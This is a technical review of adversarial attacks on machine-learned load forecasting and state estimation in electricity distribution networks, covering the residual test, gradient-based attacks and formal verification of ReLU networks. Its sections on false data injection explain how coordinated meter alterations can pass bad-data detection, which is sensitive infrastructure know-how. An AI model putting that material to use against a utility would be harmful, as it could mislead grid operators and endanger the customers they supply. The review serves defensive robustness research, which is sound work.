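# Adversarial Robustness of Learned Forecasting and State Estimation in Power Distribution Networks

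## Forecasting and state estimation in distribution networks, and how they can be attacked

A power distribution network is the medium- and low-voltage part of the electricity grid, which carries power from substations to customers. A distribution line leaving a substation is called a feeder. To run the network, an operator needs a load forecast, which predicts electricity demand for the coming hours or days. The operator also needs to know the network's present state, meaning the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every point. State estimation is the process of computing this state from incomplete, noisy measurements.

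Forecasting in distribution networks increasingly relies on machine-learning models, and researchers have proposed them for state estimation too. A small, well-chosen change to such a model's input can cause a large error in its output, a weakness known mainly from spam filters and image recognition. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand such changes. In a distribution network, the inputs are meter readings, weather data and voltage measurements, and the outputs guide decisions about physical equipment.

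### From the meter to the control room

Most of the data start at customers' meters. *How many smart meters are installed in the United States*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), defines a smart meter as one that records electricity use at least once an hour and delivers its readings at least once a day. EIA counted 118.7 million of them in 2021, 72% of all US meters. *US smart meter penetration to top 90% by 2030* (Rogerson, 2025) reports a share of 82% for North America in 2024, based on figures from the market researcher Berg Insight. Coverage is good, but a reading that arrives the next morning is of little use for estimating the present voltage. Utilities also have not always used the data for operations. *Advanced Distribution Management Systems*, an undated page from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), describes their use as limited to billing and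 outage detection.

Live data come from far fewer places. Substations send measurements through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system a utility uses to read and switch remote equipment. Some feeders also have phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current with precise time stamps, but these are too expensive to install on most of the network. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2023) uses a simulated distribution feeder with six of these units and 33 buses (nodes where lines and loads meet).

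*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) describes how forecasting data move through a distribution network's systems. Weather data come from third-party services outside the utility, over external networks, while load data travel from substations to the control centre. Both end up at a forecasting server, and operators use its output for planning. NREL lists separate control-room systems for SCADA, outages, maps, meter data and distribution management. State estimation is one function of the distribution management system.

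Several operating decisions depend on forecasts and state estimates. Dispatch, the choice of how much each generator or battery produces, is based on expected demand. So are hourly prices and the timing of maintenance, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks*. Voltage control uses the state estimate at points without instruments. A typical rule moves a transformer's tap changer, a switch that raises or lowers the output voltage in steps, whenever the estimated voltage at some bus leaves its permitted band. Afrin and Ardakanian set the band at 5% either side of the nominal value. If the estimate is wrong, the controller can miss a real violation, or respond to a false one and push an acceptable voltage out of its band.

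Restoring supply after an outage depends even more directly on the forecast. A restoration planner chooses the order in which to reconnect loads so that generation covers them at every stage. In the formulation of Chao and colleagues, the forecast load appears in both the maximised objective and the power balance constraint. If the forecast is too low, the plan reconnects more demand than the local generators can supply.

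### The load forecast

A load forecast is a regression, that is, a function fitted to past examples. For each past hour, Chao and colleagues record the load, the weather and a time index such as the hour of the day. The last H hours, stacked as rows, form an input matrix X with one column for each variable. The model f(X; θ) turns this matrix into a predicted load, where θ stands for all the model's adjustable weights. Training selects the θ that minimises

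(1/N) Σₜ ‖f(Xₜ; θ) − Lₜ‖,

the average distance, over N past samples, between the prediction and the load Lₜ that actually occurred.

The inputs in X differ between studies, and so does the data an attacker could alter. Zhou and colleagues use no weather data. Their model takes readings from many separate meters over several time steps and outputs the total demand of the simulated distribution feeder. It is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. An attack on this model alters readings across customers' meters, whereas an attack on the forecaster of Chao and colleagues alters a few columns of weather data.

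A regression can only reproduce patterns that its training data contain. After a blackout, demand overshoots, because heating and cooling equipment that normally runs at different times starts all at once. Engineers call this cold load pickup, and Chao and colleagues model it as

P(t) = P₀ (1 + a·e^(−(t−t₀)/τ)).

Here P₀ is the normal demand, a is the relative size of the overshoot, t₀ is the moment of reconnection, and τ sets how fast the excess fades. A forecaster trained on ordinary days will miss this surge even without an attack.

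### State estimation and the residual test

State estimation begins from the measurement model

z = h(x) + e.

The vector z holds the m measurements. The vector x is the state, with n unknown voltage magnitudes and angles. The function h comes from the power-flow equations, the physical laws that fix what every instrument would read if the state were x, and e is the measurement error. The usual method, weighted least squares, picks the state that minimises

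J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²,

where σᵢ² is the error variance of measurement i. Accurate instruments have a small σᵢ and pull hard on the answer, and poor ones pull weakly. If h is close to linear, so that h(x) = Hx for a matrix H, the solution has a closed form:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀWz,

with W the diagonal matrix of the weights 1/σᵢ². Afrin and Ardakanian point out that the linear version works badly in distribution networks, so practitioners iterate. Mamudi, Stiasny and Cremer (2026), in *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation*, give the step. At the current guess, compute the matrix H of derivatives of h, solve

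(HᵀWH) Δx = HᵀW(z − h(x)),

add Δx to the guess, and repeat until the correction is negligible.

State estimation requires at least as many independent measurements as unknowns, and distribution networks rarely have that many. The medium-voltage test network of Mamudi and colleagues has 15 buses and 28 unknowns, but only 17 real measurements. Pseudo-measurements, which are values derived from past data or aggregated meter readings, fill the gap. They are much less accurate than real measurements. In the same study, load instruments are assigned errors of 1 to 5%, and pseudo-measurements are assigned a spread of 10 to 30%.

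The standard check for bad data is the residual test. Once the estimator has settled on x̂, it computes J(x̂), the weighted sum of squared disagreements between what the instruments reported and what they should have reported if x̂ were true. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the stated variances, J(x̂) follows a chi-square distribution with d = m − n degrees of freedom. The operator picks a significance level α, the share of clean samples allowed to cause a false alarm, and looks up the matching threshold. The test raises an alarm when

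J(x̂) ≥ χ²(d, α).

After an alarm the operator can fall back on an earlier estimate, or find the offending measurement, drop it and estimate again.

In the 33-bus feeder of Afrin and Ardakanian, the measurement vector has 210 entries and the state has 162, so d = 48, and with α = 0.05 the threshold is 65.17. But 192 of the 210 entries are pseudo-measurements of power use. Without them, 18 voltage readings would have to determine 162 unknowns, and there would be no redundancy to test. The consultancy EnerNex (2020) likewise says that distribution networks in general have no surplus data, which makes bad-data detection difficult. In transmission networks, the high-voltage part of the grid, redundancy is high and the test is routine.

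The test measures how well the data agree with each other, without reference to the true state, so an alteration that imitates a different possible state of the network leaves J(x̂) unchanged. How strict the test is depends on the variances that the operator enters. Afrin and Ardakanian base these on how much each quantity varied over a day, and they observe that a year's data would give larger variances and therefore a less strict test.

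### Why distribution networks invite learned estimators

Scarce live measurements are the first reason to look for an alternative to weighted least squares. Mamudi and colleagues call full instrumentation economically infeasible. De la Varga, Morales and Pineda (2025) explain in *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* that live data are sparse, while the abundant meter data arrive late and become outdated as operators reconfigure lines and customers add solar panels. A large archive therefore does not help if most of it predates these changes.

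The physical network also makes state estimation difficult. Distribution lines carry three phases with unequal loads, so the estimator cannot treat the three phases as one. The lines are also short and have a high ratio of resistance to reactance, which can make the matrix HᵀWH nearly singular and cause the iteration to converge slowly or fail. In addition, h requires an accurate model of the network, including every line, transformer and switch position. Afrin and Ardakanian state that most distribution systems today have no such model.

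A neural network can learn the map from measurements to state from examples, without using h. Other designs keep the physical model and use learning to supply a good starting point for the iteration, to generate pseudo-measurements, or to remove connections in the neural network that have no counterpart in the power network. In one simpler method, De la Varga and colleagues find the past moments whose live measurements most resemble the present ones and use the delayed readings from those moments as pseudo-measurements.

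The lack of a network model is a weaker reason to use a learned estimator than it first appears. The estimator needs examples of true states to learn from. Nobody measures these everywhere, so researchers generate them by solving the power-flow equations, which also requires a network model. The residual test requires h, so an operator who adopts a learned estimator because no model is available also gives up the test in its standard form.

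### The vocabulary of attacks

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the data or updates used to train a model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses this division and separately classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, and a black-box attacker knows only its inputs and outputs. NIST also uses the term "gray-box" for cases in between.

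These labels describe what an attacker knows about the model, not how much of the data the attacker can read or change. Afrin and Ardakanian's attack is black-box, yet their attacker can read and overwrite every sensor reading in real time and read the estimator's output. Chao and colleagues use the same label for an attacker who can query the forecasting model and alter weather inputs. A black-box result is therefore not by itself evidence that an attack would be easy.

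An attacker who lacks the model's weights has two ways to work out which input changes would increase the model's error. The first is to estimate the effect of each input by querying the model. Chao and colleagues raise a single input by a small amount δ, lower it by the same amount, and divide the difference in the resulting error by 2δ, which approximates the slope. This takes two queries per input, or 192 queries for 24 hours of four weather variables, and the attacker must repeat them at every step. The second is to train a surrogate model to imitate the target. Alterations computed on the surrogate often mislead the target as well, which is called transfer. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) documented transfer between models of different types, including neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines.

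False data injection, an older term from power engineering, means altering measurements so that the estimate is wrong but the residual test does not detect the change. Kortmann and Cramer (2026) write in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* that energy researchers often use the term interchangeably with "adversarial attack". The two overlap, but classical false data injection typically requires the matrix H or the network's layout, while an evasion attack exploits the learned model and may need no network data. Either kind of attack can be untargeted, pushing the output as far as possible from the truth, or targeted, pulling it towards a value the attacker has chosen.

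Every robustness figure depends on a perturbation budget, the limit on how many inputs an attacker may change and by how much. In image recognition, the natural limit is a change too small for a person to see. Grid data have no comparable standard, and kilowatts, degrees and volts do not share a scale. Zhou and colleagues therefore set the budget as a number of meters and a maximum percentage change for each. Chao and colleagues limit the number of weather entries and the change in each. Physical constraints rule out further changes. Kortmann and Cramer remove any alteration that would lead to a forecast of solar power at night or negative wind generation, since a human reader would notice it at once.

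An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats testing against such attacks as a necessary part of proposing any defence. The attack is designed after the defence is complete and is restricted only by the agreed budget and access. Adaptive testing is hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although most had already undergone some adaptive testing. Testing a load forecaster's defence against standard attacks alone therefore gives only weak evidence that it is robust.

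### The fast gradient sign method

Most experiments on grid models use one formula or its iterated form. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for image classifiers, as the fast gradient sign method. With u for the model's input, since x already stands for the state of the network, it reads

u′ = u + ε · sign(∇ᵤ ℓ(θ, u, y)).

- u is the original input, for example the vector of 210 measurements.
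- u′ is the altered input that the model receives.
- θ stands for the model's trained weights, which the attack leaves unchanged.
- y is the correct output, such as the true load or the true voltages.
- ℓ is the loss, a measure of how far the model's output lies from y.
- ∇ᵤ ℓ is the gradient, the list of slopes that give how fast the loss rises as each input rises.
- sign keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1 (or 0 for a flat one).
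- ε is the budget, the amount by which each input moves.

The method moves every input by the full permitted amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why this works using a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average magnitude m, these changes shift the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. Changes of the same size but with random signs mostly cancel out. For 210 inputs with weights of equal magnitude, they typically shift the output by about 14.5·ε·m, compared with 210·ε·m when every change pushes the output in the same direction. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same mechanism to work.

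On a curved function one big step can overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the authors of the single-step method designed it for speed and not to find the best alteration. The iterated form, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) presented in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

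u₀ = u,  uₖ₊₁ = Clip(uₖ + α · sign(∇ᵤ ℓ(θ, uₖ, y))).

- uₖ is the altered input after k steps.
- α is the size of one step, smaller than ε.
- Clip pulls back any input that has strayed more than ε from its original value, so that the result stays within the budget.

The other symbols keep their meaning. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent is the same procedure started from a random point within the budget, and it also allows other measures of the size of a change.

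In forecasting, unlike in image recognition, the attacker does not know y, because it lies in the future. Kortmann and Cramer present a white-box attack on price forecasts built on recorded German market data, with no network model. They replace y with the forecaster's own unaltered output plus a little random noise. Without the noise, the squared error and its slope would both be zero at the starting point, and the method would have no direction to follow. Chao and colleagues use a reference load that the attacker estimates from historical profiles or from a surrogate forecast.

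### Robustness, resilience and ordinary error

Robustness is how little a model's output worsens when someone alters its input within a set limit. Resilience is how well the grid keeps supplying customers, or resumes supplying them, when a prediction is wrong. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues use "resilience" in their title, but they measure prediction error, so they are studying robustness as defined here. Chao and colleagues study resilience, because they also check whether a restoration plan based on the altered forecast would work. De la Varga and colleagues use "robust" differently. Their estimator guards against pseudo-measurements drawn from the wrong statistical distribution, and they state that this does not protect against hostile data.

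Forecast error alone is a poor measure of the risk to customers. A large error at three in the morning may do no harm if the feeder has spare capacity, while a small error can stop a restoration when a few batteries are supplying an isolated part of the network and have no margin left.

Models also err when there is no attacker, and a fair experiment has to compare the two cases. Instrument noise scatters around the true value and largely averages out. A broken sensor usually disagrees with its neighbours, and the residual test can catch this if there is enough redundancy. In unusual weather the data are correct, but the model errs because it has seen few similar days. Unlike these sources of error, an attacker chooses changes to the data based on the model, so the changes fall where the model is most sensitive. Adding random noise of size ε to the inputs is therefore no substitute for an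 attack of size ε.

Plain bias is the hardest error to distinguish from deliberate tampering. If a utility has put customers in the wrong category, its pseudo-measurements can all be too low. Mamudi and colleagues found in simulation that such a bias leaves the estimator's stated uncertainty unchanged, even as the true voltages fall outside the stated range far more often than they should. An operator who discovers such an error in the records cannot tell from its size or persistence whether it was deliberate.

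### Test networks and kinds of evidence

Few utilities publish data on their networks, so researchers rely on shared models. The IEEE test feeders are published descriptions of the lines and loads of small networks, which let different groups run comparable experiments. The 33-bus and 123-bus feeders are the most common in this research. OpenDSS is an open-source program that solves the power flow of a distribution network with unbalanced phases. GridLAB-D simulates a distribution network together with its customers' appliances, including heating and air conditioning. Studies often combine recorded and simulated data. For example, Afrin and Ardakanian took recorded consumption from 390 US apartments, added noise to create more households, distributed these over a 33-bus feeder and computed the voltages in OpenDSS.

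Evidence about attacks comes from proofs, experiments on trained models, simulations of grid operation and test platforms, and none of these can replace the others. A proof covers every input within its range, but only under its assumptions, which may include a linear measurement function h or an attacker who knows the network exactly. An experiment can show that a trained model has a weakness on the data used, but it cannot show that the model is safe, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. Simulations of grid operation show how errors in forecasts or state estimates affect voltages and lost supply, but the results depend on the control rules and reserves that the researcher has programmed. Test platforms add delays and device behaviour that pure simulation leaves out, especially in hardware-in-the-loop tests, where real devices exchange signals with a simulated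 grid in real time.

Records from operating grids are the only direct evidence of how often such attacks happen, and they are scarce. NIST observes that many evasion attacks have been demonstrated only in research settings, and the prominent real-world cases it describes come from face recognition, phishing detection and malware classification. In the phishing case, the attackers cropped, masked or blurred their images instead of using gradients. Gradient methods may therefore differ from what an intruder would do to a utility, though they remain a sensible way to look for the worst case. Engineering practice shows which protections utilities can install and maintain on equipment they already own, a question that proofs and experiments mostly leave open.

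## What can be proved about undetectable changes and worst-case errors

Two kinds of proof apply to attacks on forecasting and state estimation. The first shows that certain altered measurements pass the residual test whatever threshold the operator sets. The second limits how much a model's output can change when its inputs change by no more than a set amount.

### Changes that leave the residual as it was

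The best-known result concerns the linear measurement model, z = Hx + e. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, consider an attacker who adds a vector a to the measurements, so that the control centre receives z + a. Suppose that a = Hc, where c is any vector with one entry for each state variable. The least-squares formula then gives

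x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c,

so the estimate moves by exactly c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old residual. Every entry stays the same, so J(x̂) stays the same too, and so does any other check that uses only the residual. The size of c plays no part in the argument: a large shift passes as easily as a small one. In physical terms, Hc is the change that the instruments would show if the state had really moved by c.

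For example, suppose a network has three equally accurate meters that read x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The rows of H are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the only available check is whether the first two readings add up to the third. The change (0.1, 0, 0.1) equals H times (0.1, 0), so adding it to the readings raises the estimate of x₁ by 0.1. The residual does not change because the readings still add up.

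The change (0.1, 0, 0) introduces a mismatch of 0.1 in the sum. Least squares spreads this mismatch evenly over the three meters, so the estimate moves by about (0.067, −0.033) and the residual changes by about (0.033, 0.033, −0.033), a vector of length 0.1/√3, or about 0.058. If the readings are otherwise perfect and each meter's σ is 0.01, J is about 33, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. If σ is 0.05, J is only about 1.3 and the test does not detect the change.

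The residual test amounts to m − n independent consistency checks. To pass them all, an attacker who controls k meters has to solve m − n linear equations in k unknowns. A non-zero solution always exists when there are more unknowns than equations, and Liu and colleagues use this to prove that any k meters are enough if k > m − n. In the small example, any two of the three meters are enough.

Far fewer meters are often enough, because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby state variables. Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated data from standard transmission networks with 9 to 300 buses, using the linear "DC" model, which keeps only voltage angles and real power. Their attacker knew H and could alter the selected meters. In the 300-bus network, altering ten of the 1,122 meters was usually enough to shift one chosen state variable by a chosen amount. With randomly selected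 meters, the chance of finding an undetectable change rose quickly once the attacker controlled more than 20% of them, and finding one was almost certain above 60%.

Liu and colleagues call the requirements for their attack strong. The matrix H changes whenever crews take equipment out for maintenance or a line fails, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in physically protected substations. An experienced operator might also notice that an estimate looks wrong even when it passes the test.

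If the operator can guarantee that a group of meters is untouched, and that group alone determines the state, then no undetectable change exists. Such a change would have to be zero on every protected meter, which forces c to be zero. In the three-meter example, protecting any two meters is enough.

An attacker without an exact solution can still use the slack in the alarm threshold. If τ is the largest residual length that passes, the unaltered readings leave the attacker a margin of τₐ = τ − ‖z − Hx̂‖, and any change with ‖a − Hc‖ ≤ τₐ gets through. The resulting error in the estimate has no maximum when an exact solution exists for the attacker's meters, but Liu and colleagues prove that otherwise it has a finite maximum proportional to τₐ. For an attacker who controls only the first of the three meters, the factor is √(5/3), or about 1.29.

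### Nonlinear equations, scarce measurements and learned estimators

Distribution networks depart from this model in several ways, and the first is that h is not linear. The undetectable change then takes the form

a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂),

a version of the formula in *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024). At the state x̂ + c, the altered readings disagree with the equations by z + a − h(x̂ + c), which equals z − h(x̂). The value of J at that point is therefore the old value. The estimator looks for the state with the smallest J, so its final value cannot be higher than before, provided that it finds the minimum. The estimate itself may settle slightly away from x̂ + c, because the sensitivities change with the state.

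In the linear case, a depends only on H and c, but in the nonlinear case it also depends on the present state, so the attacker needs a good estimate of the voltages in the affected area. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) adds that nonlinear estimation has no closed-form solution to work from. An attacker who uses the linear formula anyway leaves a mismatch that grows with the square of the shift. For example, a meter might read the power drawn by a fixed resistance, which varies as the square of the voltage. To imitate a voltage rise from 1.00 to 1.05, the linear formula adds 0.1 to the reading and the exact one adds 0.1025. For a rise to 1.10, the figures are 0.2 and 0.21, so doubling the shift quadruples the mismatch from 0.0025 to 0.01.

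These extra demands do not remove the weakness. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015) constructs undetectable changes for nonlinear estimation in a simulated transmission network, restricting the alterations to a suitable part of it. There is less evidence on distribution feeders. The survey *False Data Injection Threats in Active Distribution Systems* (2021) describes simulations by Zhuang and colleagues on the IEEE 13-bus and 37-bus feeders with three unbalanced phases. Over 100 random trials, the largest normalised residual was about the same with and without the coordinated attack, whereas a crude alteration raised it to 5, above the alarm threshold. However, their estimator was linear, so the experiment tests the effect of unbalanced phases more than the effect of nonlinearity.

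Scarce measurements matter more than nonlinearity. If m = n, no measurements are left to check the others, so the residual is always zero and every change is undetectable. Pseudo-measurements raise m, but they provide weak checks. With the σ values that Mamudi and colleagues assigned, a 10% disagreement adds 0.25 to J at a pseudo-measurement with a σ of 20%, compared with 100 at an instrument with a σ of 1%.

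Pseudo-measurements limit an attacker who can alter only live readings, because the false state must agree with all the assumed loads. Some false states do, such as one in which the substation voltage is higher but every load is unchanged. Voltages then rise along the whole feeder, and readings altered to match this pattern contradict none of the pseudo-measurements. In the 33-bus feeder of Afrin and Ardakanian, the counting rule guarantees that anyone who controls 49 entries of the measurement vector can make a change that is undetectable to linear accuracy. The rule gives no guarantee for an attacker confined to the 18 live voltage readings, who may or may not be able to make such a change.

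The proof for least squares does not directly apply to a learned estimator g, because the estimate moves by g(z + a) − g(z), which need not equal c. The physical argument still holds. Readings altered by a = Hc are the readings that a real state x + c would produce, and an accurate estimator has been trained to output x + c for such readings. No function of the present measurements alone can distinguish the two situations. Outside information can help, such as protected instruments, earlier readings or knowledge of which states are likely. A learned estimator absorbs some knowledge of likely states from its training data, which may pull its estimate of an implausible false state back towards ordinary values.

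Learning also introduces a weakness that least squares lacks. In linear least squares, the matrix (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW determines how strongly each measurement affects the estimate, and an engineer can inspect it. A neural network's sensitivity varies with its input, and a small change that matches no physical state may still move the output a long way. Ruling this out requires a bound on the network's sensitivity.

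### The worst error of a linear forecast

The bound is easiest to derive for a linear load forecast,

f(u) = b + Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ,

where uᵢ is the reading of meter i, wᵢ its weight and b a constant. Let an attacker change at most k readings, each by at most a fraction D. Reading i becomes uᵢ(1 + dᵢ), with dᵢ between −D and D, and the forecast moves by the sum of wᵢuᵢdᵢ over the altered meters. No term in this sum can exceed D|wᵢuᵢ|. The forecast therefore moves by at most

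D × (sum of the k largest terms |wᵢuᵢ|).

The limit is exact because an attacker can reach it by changing the k meters with the largest terms and choosing the sign of each dᵢ so that all the changes push the forecast in the same direction.

If 100 meters have equal readings and the model simply adds them, changing 30 of them by 20% moves the total by 0.2 × 30/100, or 6%. Zhou and colleagues set their budget in the same form, so this calculation gives a baseline for experiments like theirs. If a forecast of the total moves by more than the altered readings account for, the model has amplified the change. The baseline has to use the real distribution of demand, though. Where the 30 largest customers take 60% of the load, the same budget can move the sum by 12%.

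Linear models, as well as neural networks, can amplify small changes in their inputs. For example, a model that continues the latest trend might forecast f = 2u₁ − u₂, where u₁ is the present load and u₂ is the load an hour ago. If both loads are 100 kW, the forecast is 100 kW. Raising u₁ by 5% and lowering u₂ by 5% raises the forecast by 0.05 × (200 + 100) = 15 kW, or 15%, which is three times the percentage change in each input. The weights have opposite signs, so their effects partly offset each other when the loads rise or fall together, as they do on an ordinary day, but add up when an attacker moves the loads in opposite directions.

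### Exact worst cases for ReLU networks

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes s, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs t = max(0, s). As long as no unit switches between on (s > 0) and off, the network is linear, and its worst case follows from its weights as above. But a network with N units has up to 2ᴺ on-off patterns, and the worst input may produce any of them.

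Formal verification by mixed-integer programming searches all these patterns without listing them one by one. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, brought the method from machine-learning research to power systems. It replaces each unit by a yes-or-no variable r and four linear inequalities:

- t ≥ 0
- t ≥ s
- t ≤ U·r
- t ≤ s − L·(1 − r)

L and U are known lower and upper bounds on s. If r = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force t = s, so the unit is on. If r = 0, the first and third force t = 0, so it is off. The program maximises the change in the network's output, subject to these inequalities and the limit on each input.

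A solver solves this by branch and bound. It fixes some of the r variables, lets the others take any value between 0 and 1, and solves the resulting easier problem to get an optimistic limit for the whole branch. If the limit is no better than the best solution found so far, the solver discards the branch. When no branches remain, the best solution found is the exact worst case, and it includes an input that produces that error. The result holds for every attacker who stays within the input limits, regardless of what the attacker knows.

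A network with two units shows the procedure:

f = max(0, 2a − b) + max(0, b − a).

At a = b = 0.5 the output is 0.5. If each input can move by up to 0.1, both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum 2a − b then lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the first unit is always on. The sum b − a lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second unit can be on or off, which gives two cases.

- If b ≤ a, the second unit is off and f = 2a − b. This ranges from 0.4, at a = b = 0.4, to 0.8, at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4.
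- If b ≥ a, both units are on and f = 2a − b + b − a = a, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

The output therefore stays between 0.4 and 0.8, and the exact worst deviation from 0.5 is 0.3.

Interval arithmetic requires less computation because it treats each unit separately. The first unit outputs between 0.2 and 0.8 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so their sum lies between 0.2 and 1.0, and the deviation is at most 0.5. This bound is valid but loose, because the two units cannot reach their maximums on the same input. The first requires a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, while the second requires a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. In deep networks, the bounds become looser from layer to layer. They can still supply L and U and identify units that can never switch.

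Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied the exact method to networks that classify operating points of simulated 9-, 14- and 162-bus transmission systems as safe or unsafe. For the 9-bus classifier, which had three layers of 50 units, finding the smallest input change that alters the classification took 5.5 seconds on average. After they set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained, it took 0.3 seconds. For a 162-bus classifier with four layers of 100 units, the solver had not produced an answer after 50 minutes. A version with 80% of the weights removed took 22 seconds in one test and was no less accurate on unseen data.

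Two of their observations also apply to forecasting and estimation. First, a changed output is not always an error, since the altered input may describe an operating point that really is unsafe. They therefore computed the true classification of each altered point before counting it as a failure. Second, physically impossible inputs distort the result. In the 162-bus case, the network classified every point within 59.4% of zero generation as unsafe, while the true figure was 66.2%. When the program allowed only inputs whose generation and demand could balance, the network's figure rose to 65.2%.

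### A verified state estimator for distribution feeders

Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance*, applied the method to distribution state estimation. They first tested it on a modified IEEE 34-node feeder with three small generators and three phasor measurement units. They solved the power-flow equations for many load conditions based on smart-meter data, then trained a neural network to compute the voltages at all nodes from the simulated phasor readings. The neural network had two hidden layers of 30 units each, with batch normalisation rescaling the values between them. After training, this rescaling is linear, so it adds no yes-or-no variables to the program.

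The perturbation budget came from the accuracy of the instruments. An assumed total error of 0.05% allows each magnitude to change by up to 0.05% and each angle by up to 0.025 degrees. For each operating condition and output, the solver searched within these limits for the readings that pushed the estimate furthest above and below the true value. The result therefore includes both the model's ordinary error and the effect of the perturbation.

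Azimian and colleagues show results for the phase A nodes, and at every one the worst-case error exceeded the largest error in the test set. They report the same pattern for the other phases and for the angles. A test set contains only the errors that occurred in its samples, so its largest error understates the worst case even when instrument error is the only disturbance. The worst case fell as the training dataset grew from 7,500 to 12,500 samples, with diminishing returns.

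Azimian and colleagues also looked for the smallest perturbation of the readings that could produce a 1% error in a voltage magnitude. At node 890, the most sensitive, a change of 0.82% was enough. At node 808 the smallest such change was 10.6%, and at several nodes the solver found none. Since 0.82% is about 16 times the instrument limit, they conclude that ordinary instrument error can never cause a 1% error in the estimate.

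The proof covers perturbations up to 0.05%, a limit meant for instrument error. An attacker who can overwrite a reading can exceed that limit, and the proof does not cover larger changes. At 0.82%, the 1% guarantee fails for at least one node. The residual test does not supply a better limit, because coordinated changes of any size can pass it. An operator who wants a bound against attack has to base the limit on something else, such as the range of voltages that the feeder can physically reach or the number of instruments that an intruder could alter.

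The second test used a model of a real feeder in a US city, with 766 rooftop solar installations and a single phasor unit at its head. The worst-case error again exceeded the test-set maximum at all 642 nodes of phase A, by at least 0.00006 of the nominal voltage. No perturbation smaller than 5.4% could cause an error of 0.2%, and for 527 of the nodes the solver found no perturbation that could.

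The low sensitivity in these figures does not show that the estimator is accurate. If the voltage at the head of a feeder really rose by 5.4%, voltages along the line would normally rise by much more than 0.2%. An estimator that barely responds to such a change may be relying mostly on the typical voltages in its training data. A model that returned the same voltages whatever its instruments measured would pass any test of this kind. A verified bound is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the estimator follows real changes in the network.

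Each calculation covers a small region around one operating condition, so the guarantee holds only near the feeder conditions that Azimian and colleagues checked. To save time, they also fixed the variable r for units that had stayed on, or stayed off, throughout training. A unit's behavior in training does not prove that it cannot switch within the permitted range. If a perturbed input could switch the unit, the program would exclude that input and might understate the worst case. Fixing r is safe if interval bounds rule out switching, as they do for the first unit in the worked example.

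Computing time is the main practical obstacle. In the worst case it doubles with every additional unit, and 60 units already allow about 10¹⁸ on-off patterns. Batch normalisation helped because it let a small network match the accuracy of a large one. Without it, Azimian and colleagues needed eight layers of 500 units for similar accuracy on the 34-node feeder.

### Faster verifiers and larger networks

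Newer verifiers still use branch and bound, but they replace the general-purpose solver with a faster way of bounding each branch. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, which runs on GPUs. It bounds each unit's output above and below with straight lines, rather than a fixed interval, and carries these lines back through the network to the inputs.

In the two-unit example, the second unit's sum s = b − a lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The line 0.5s + 0.1 is never below max(0, s) in this range. Substituting it gives

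f ≤ (2a − b) + 0.5(b − a) + 0.1 = 1.5a − 0.5b + 0.1,

which is at most 0.8, the exact maximum. From below, any line αs with α between 0 and 1 will do. With α = 0, the bound is f ≥ 2a − b ≥ 0.2, which is loose. With α = 1, it is f ≥ a ≥ 0.4, which is exact. The program adjusts such slopes automatically. Where the lines remain too loose, it splits a unit into its on and off cases, as a mixed-integer solver does, and a second set of multipliers, β, takes account of the split.

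The newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, can be much faster than the mixed-integer solver Gurobi. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) compared them on a network with ten layers and 1,000 ReLUs, trained to choose generator outputs in a simulated 300-bus transmission system. The test was whether any combination of loads within 25% of nominal could make the network exceed one of 68 generator limits. With the limits raised by 20%, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that none could, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. In the easier cases, where a violation existed, α,β-CROWN took about 6 seconds and Gurobi took 35 to 43. Part of the gap may come from hardware, since α,β-CROWN ran on a powerful GPU.

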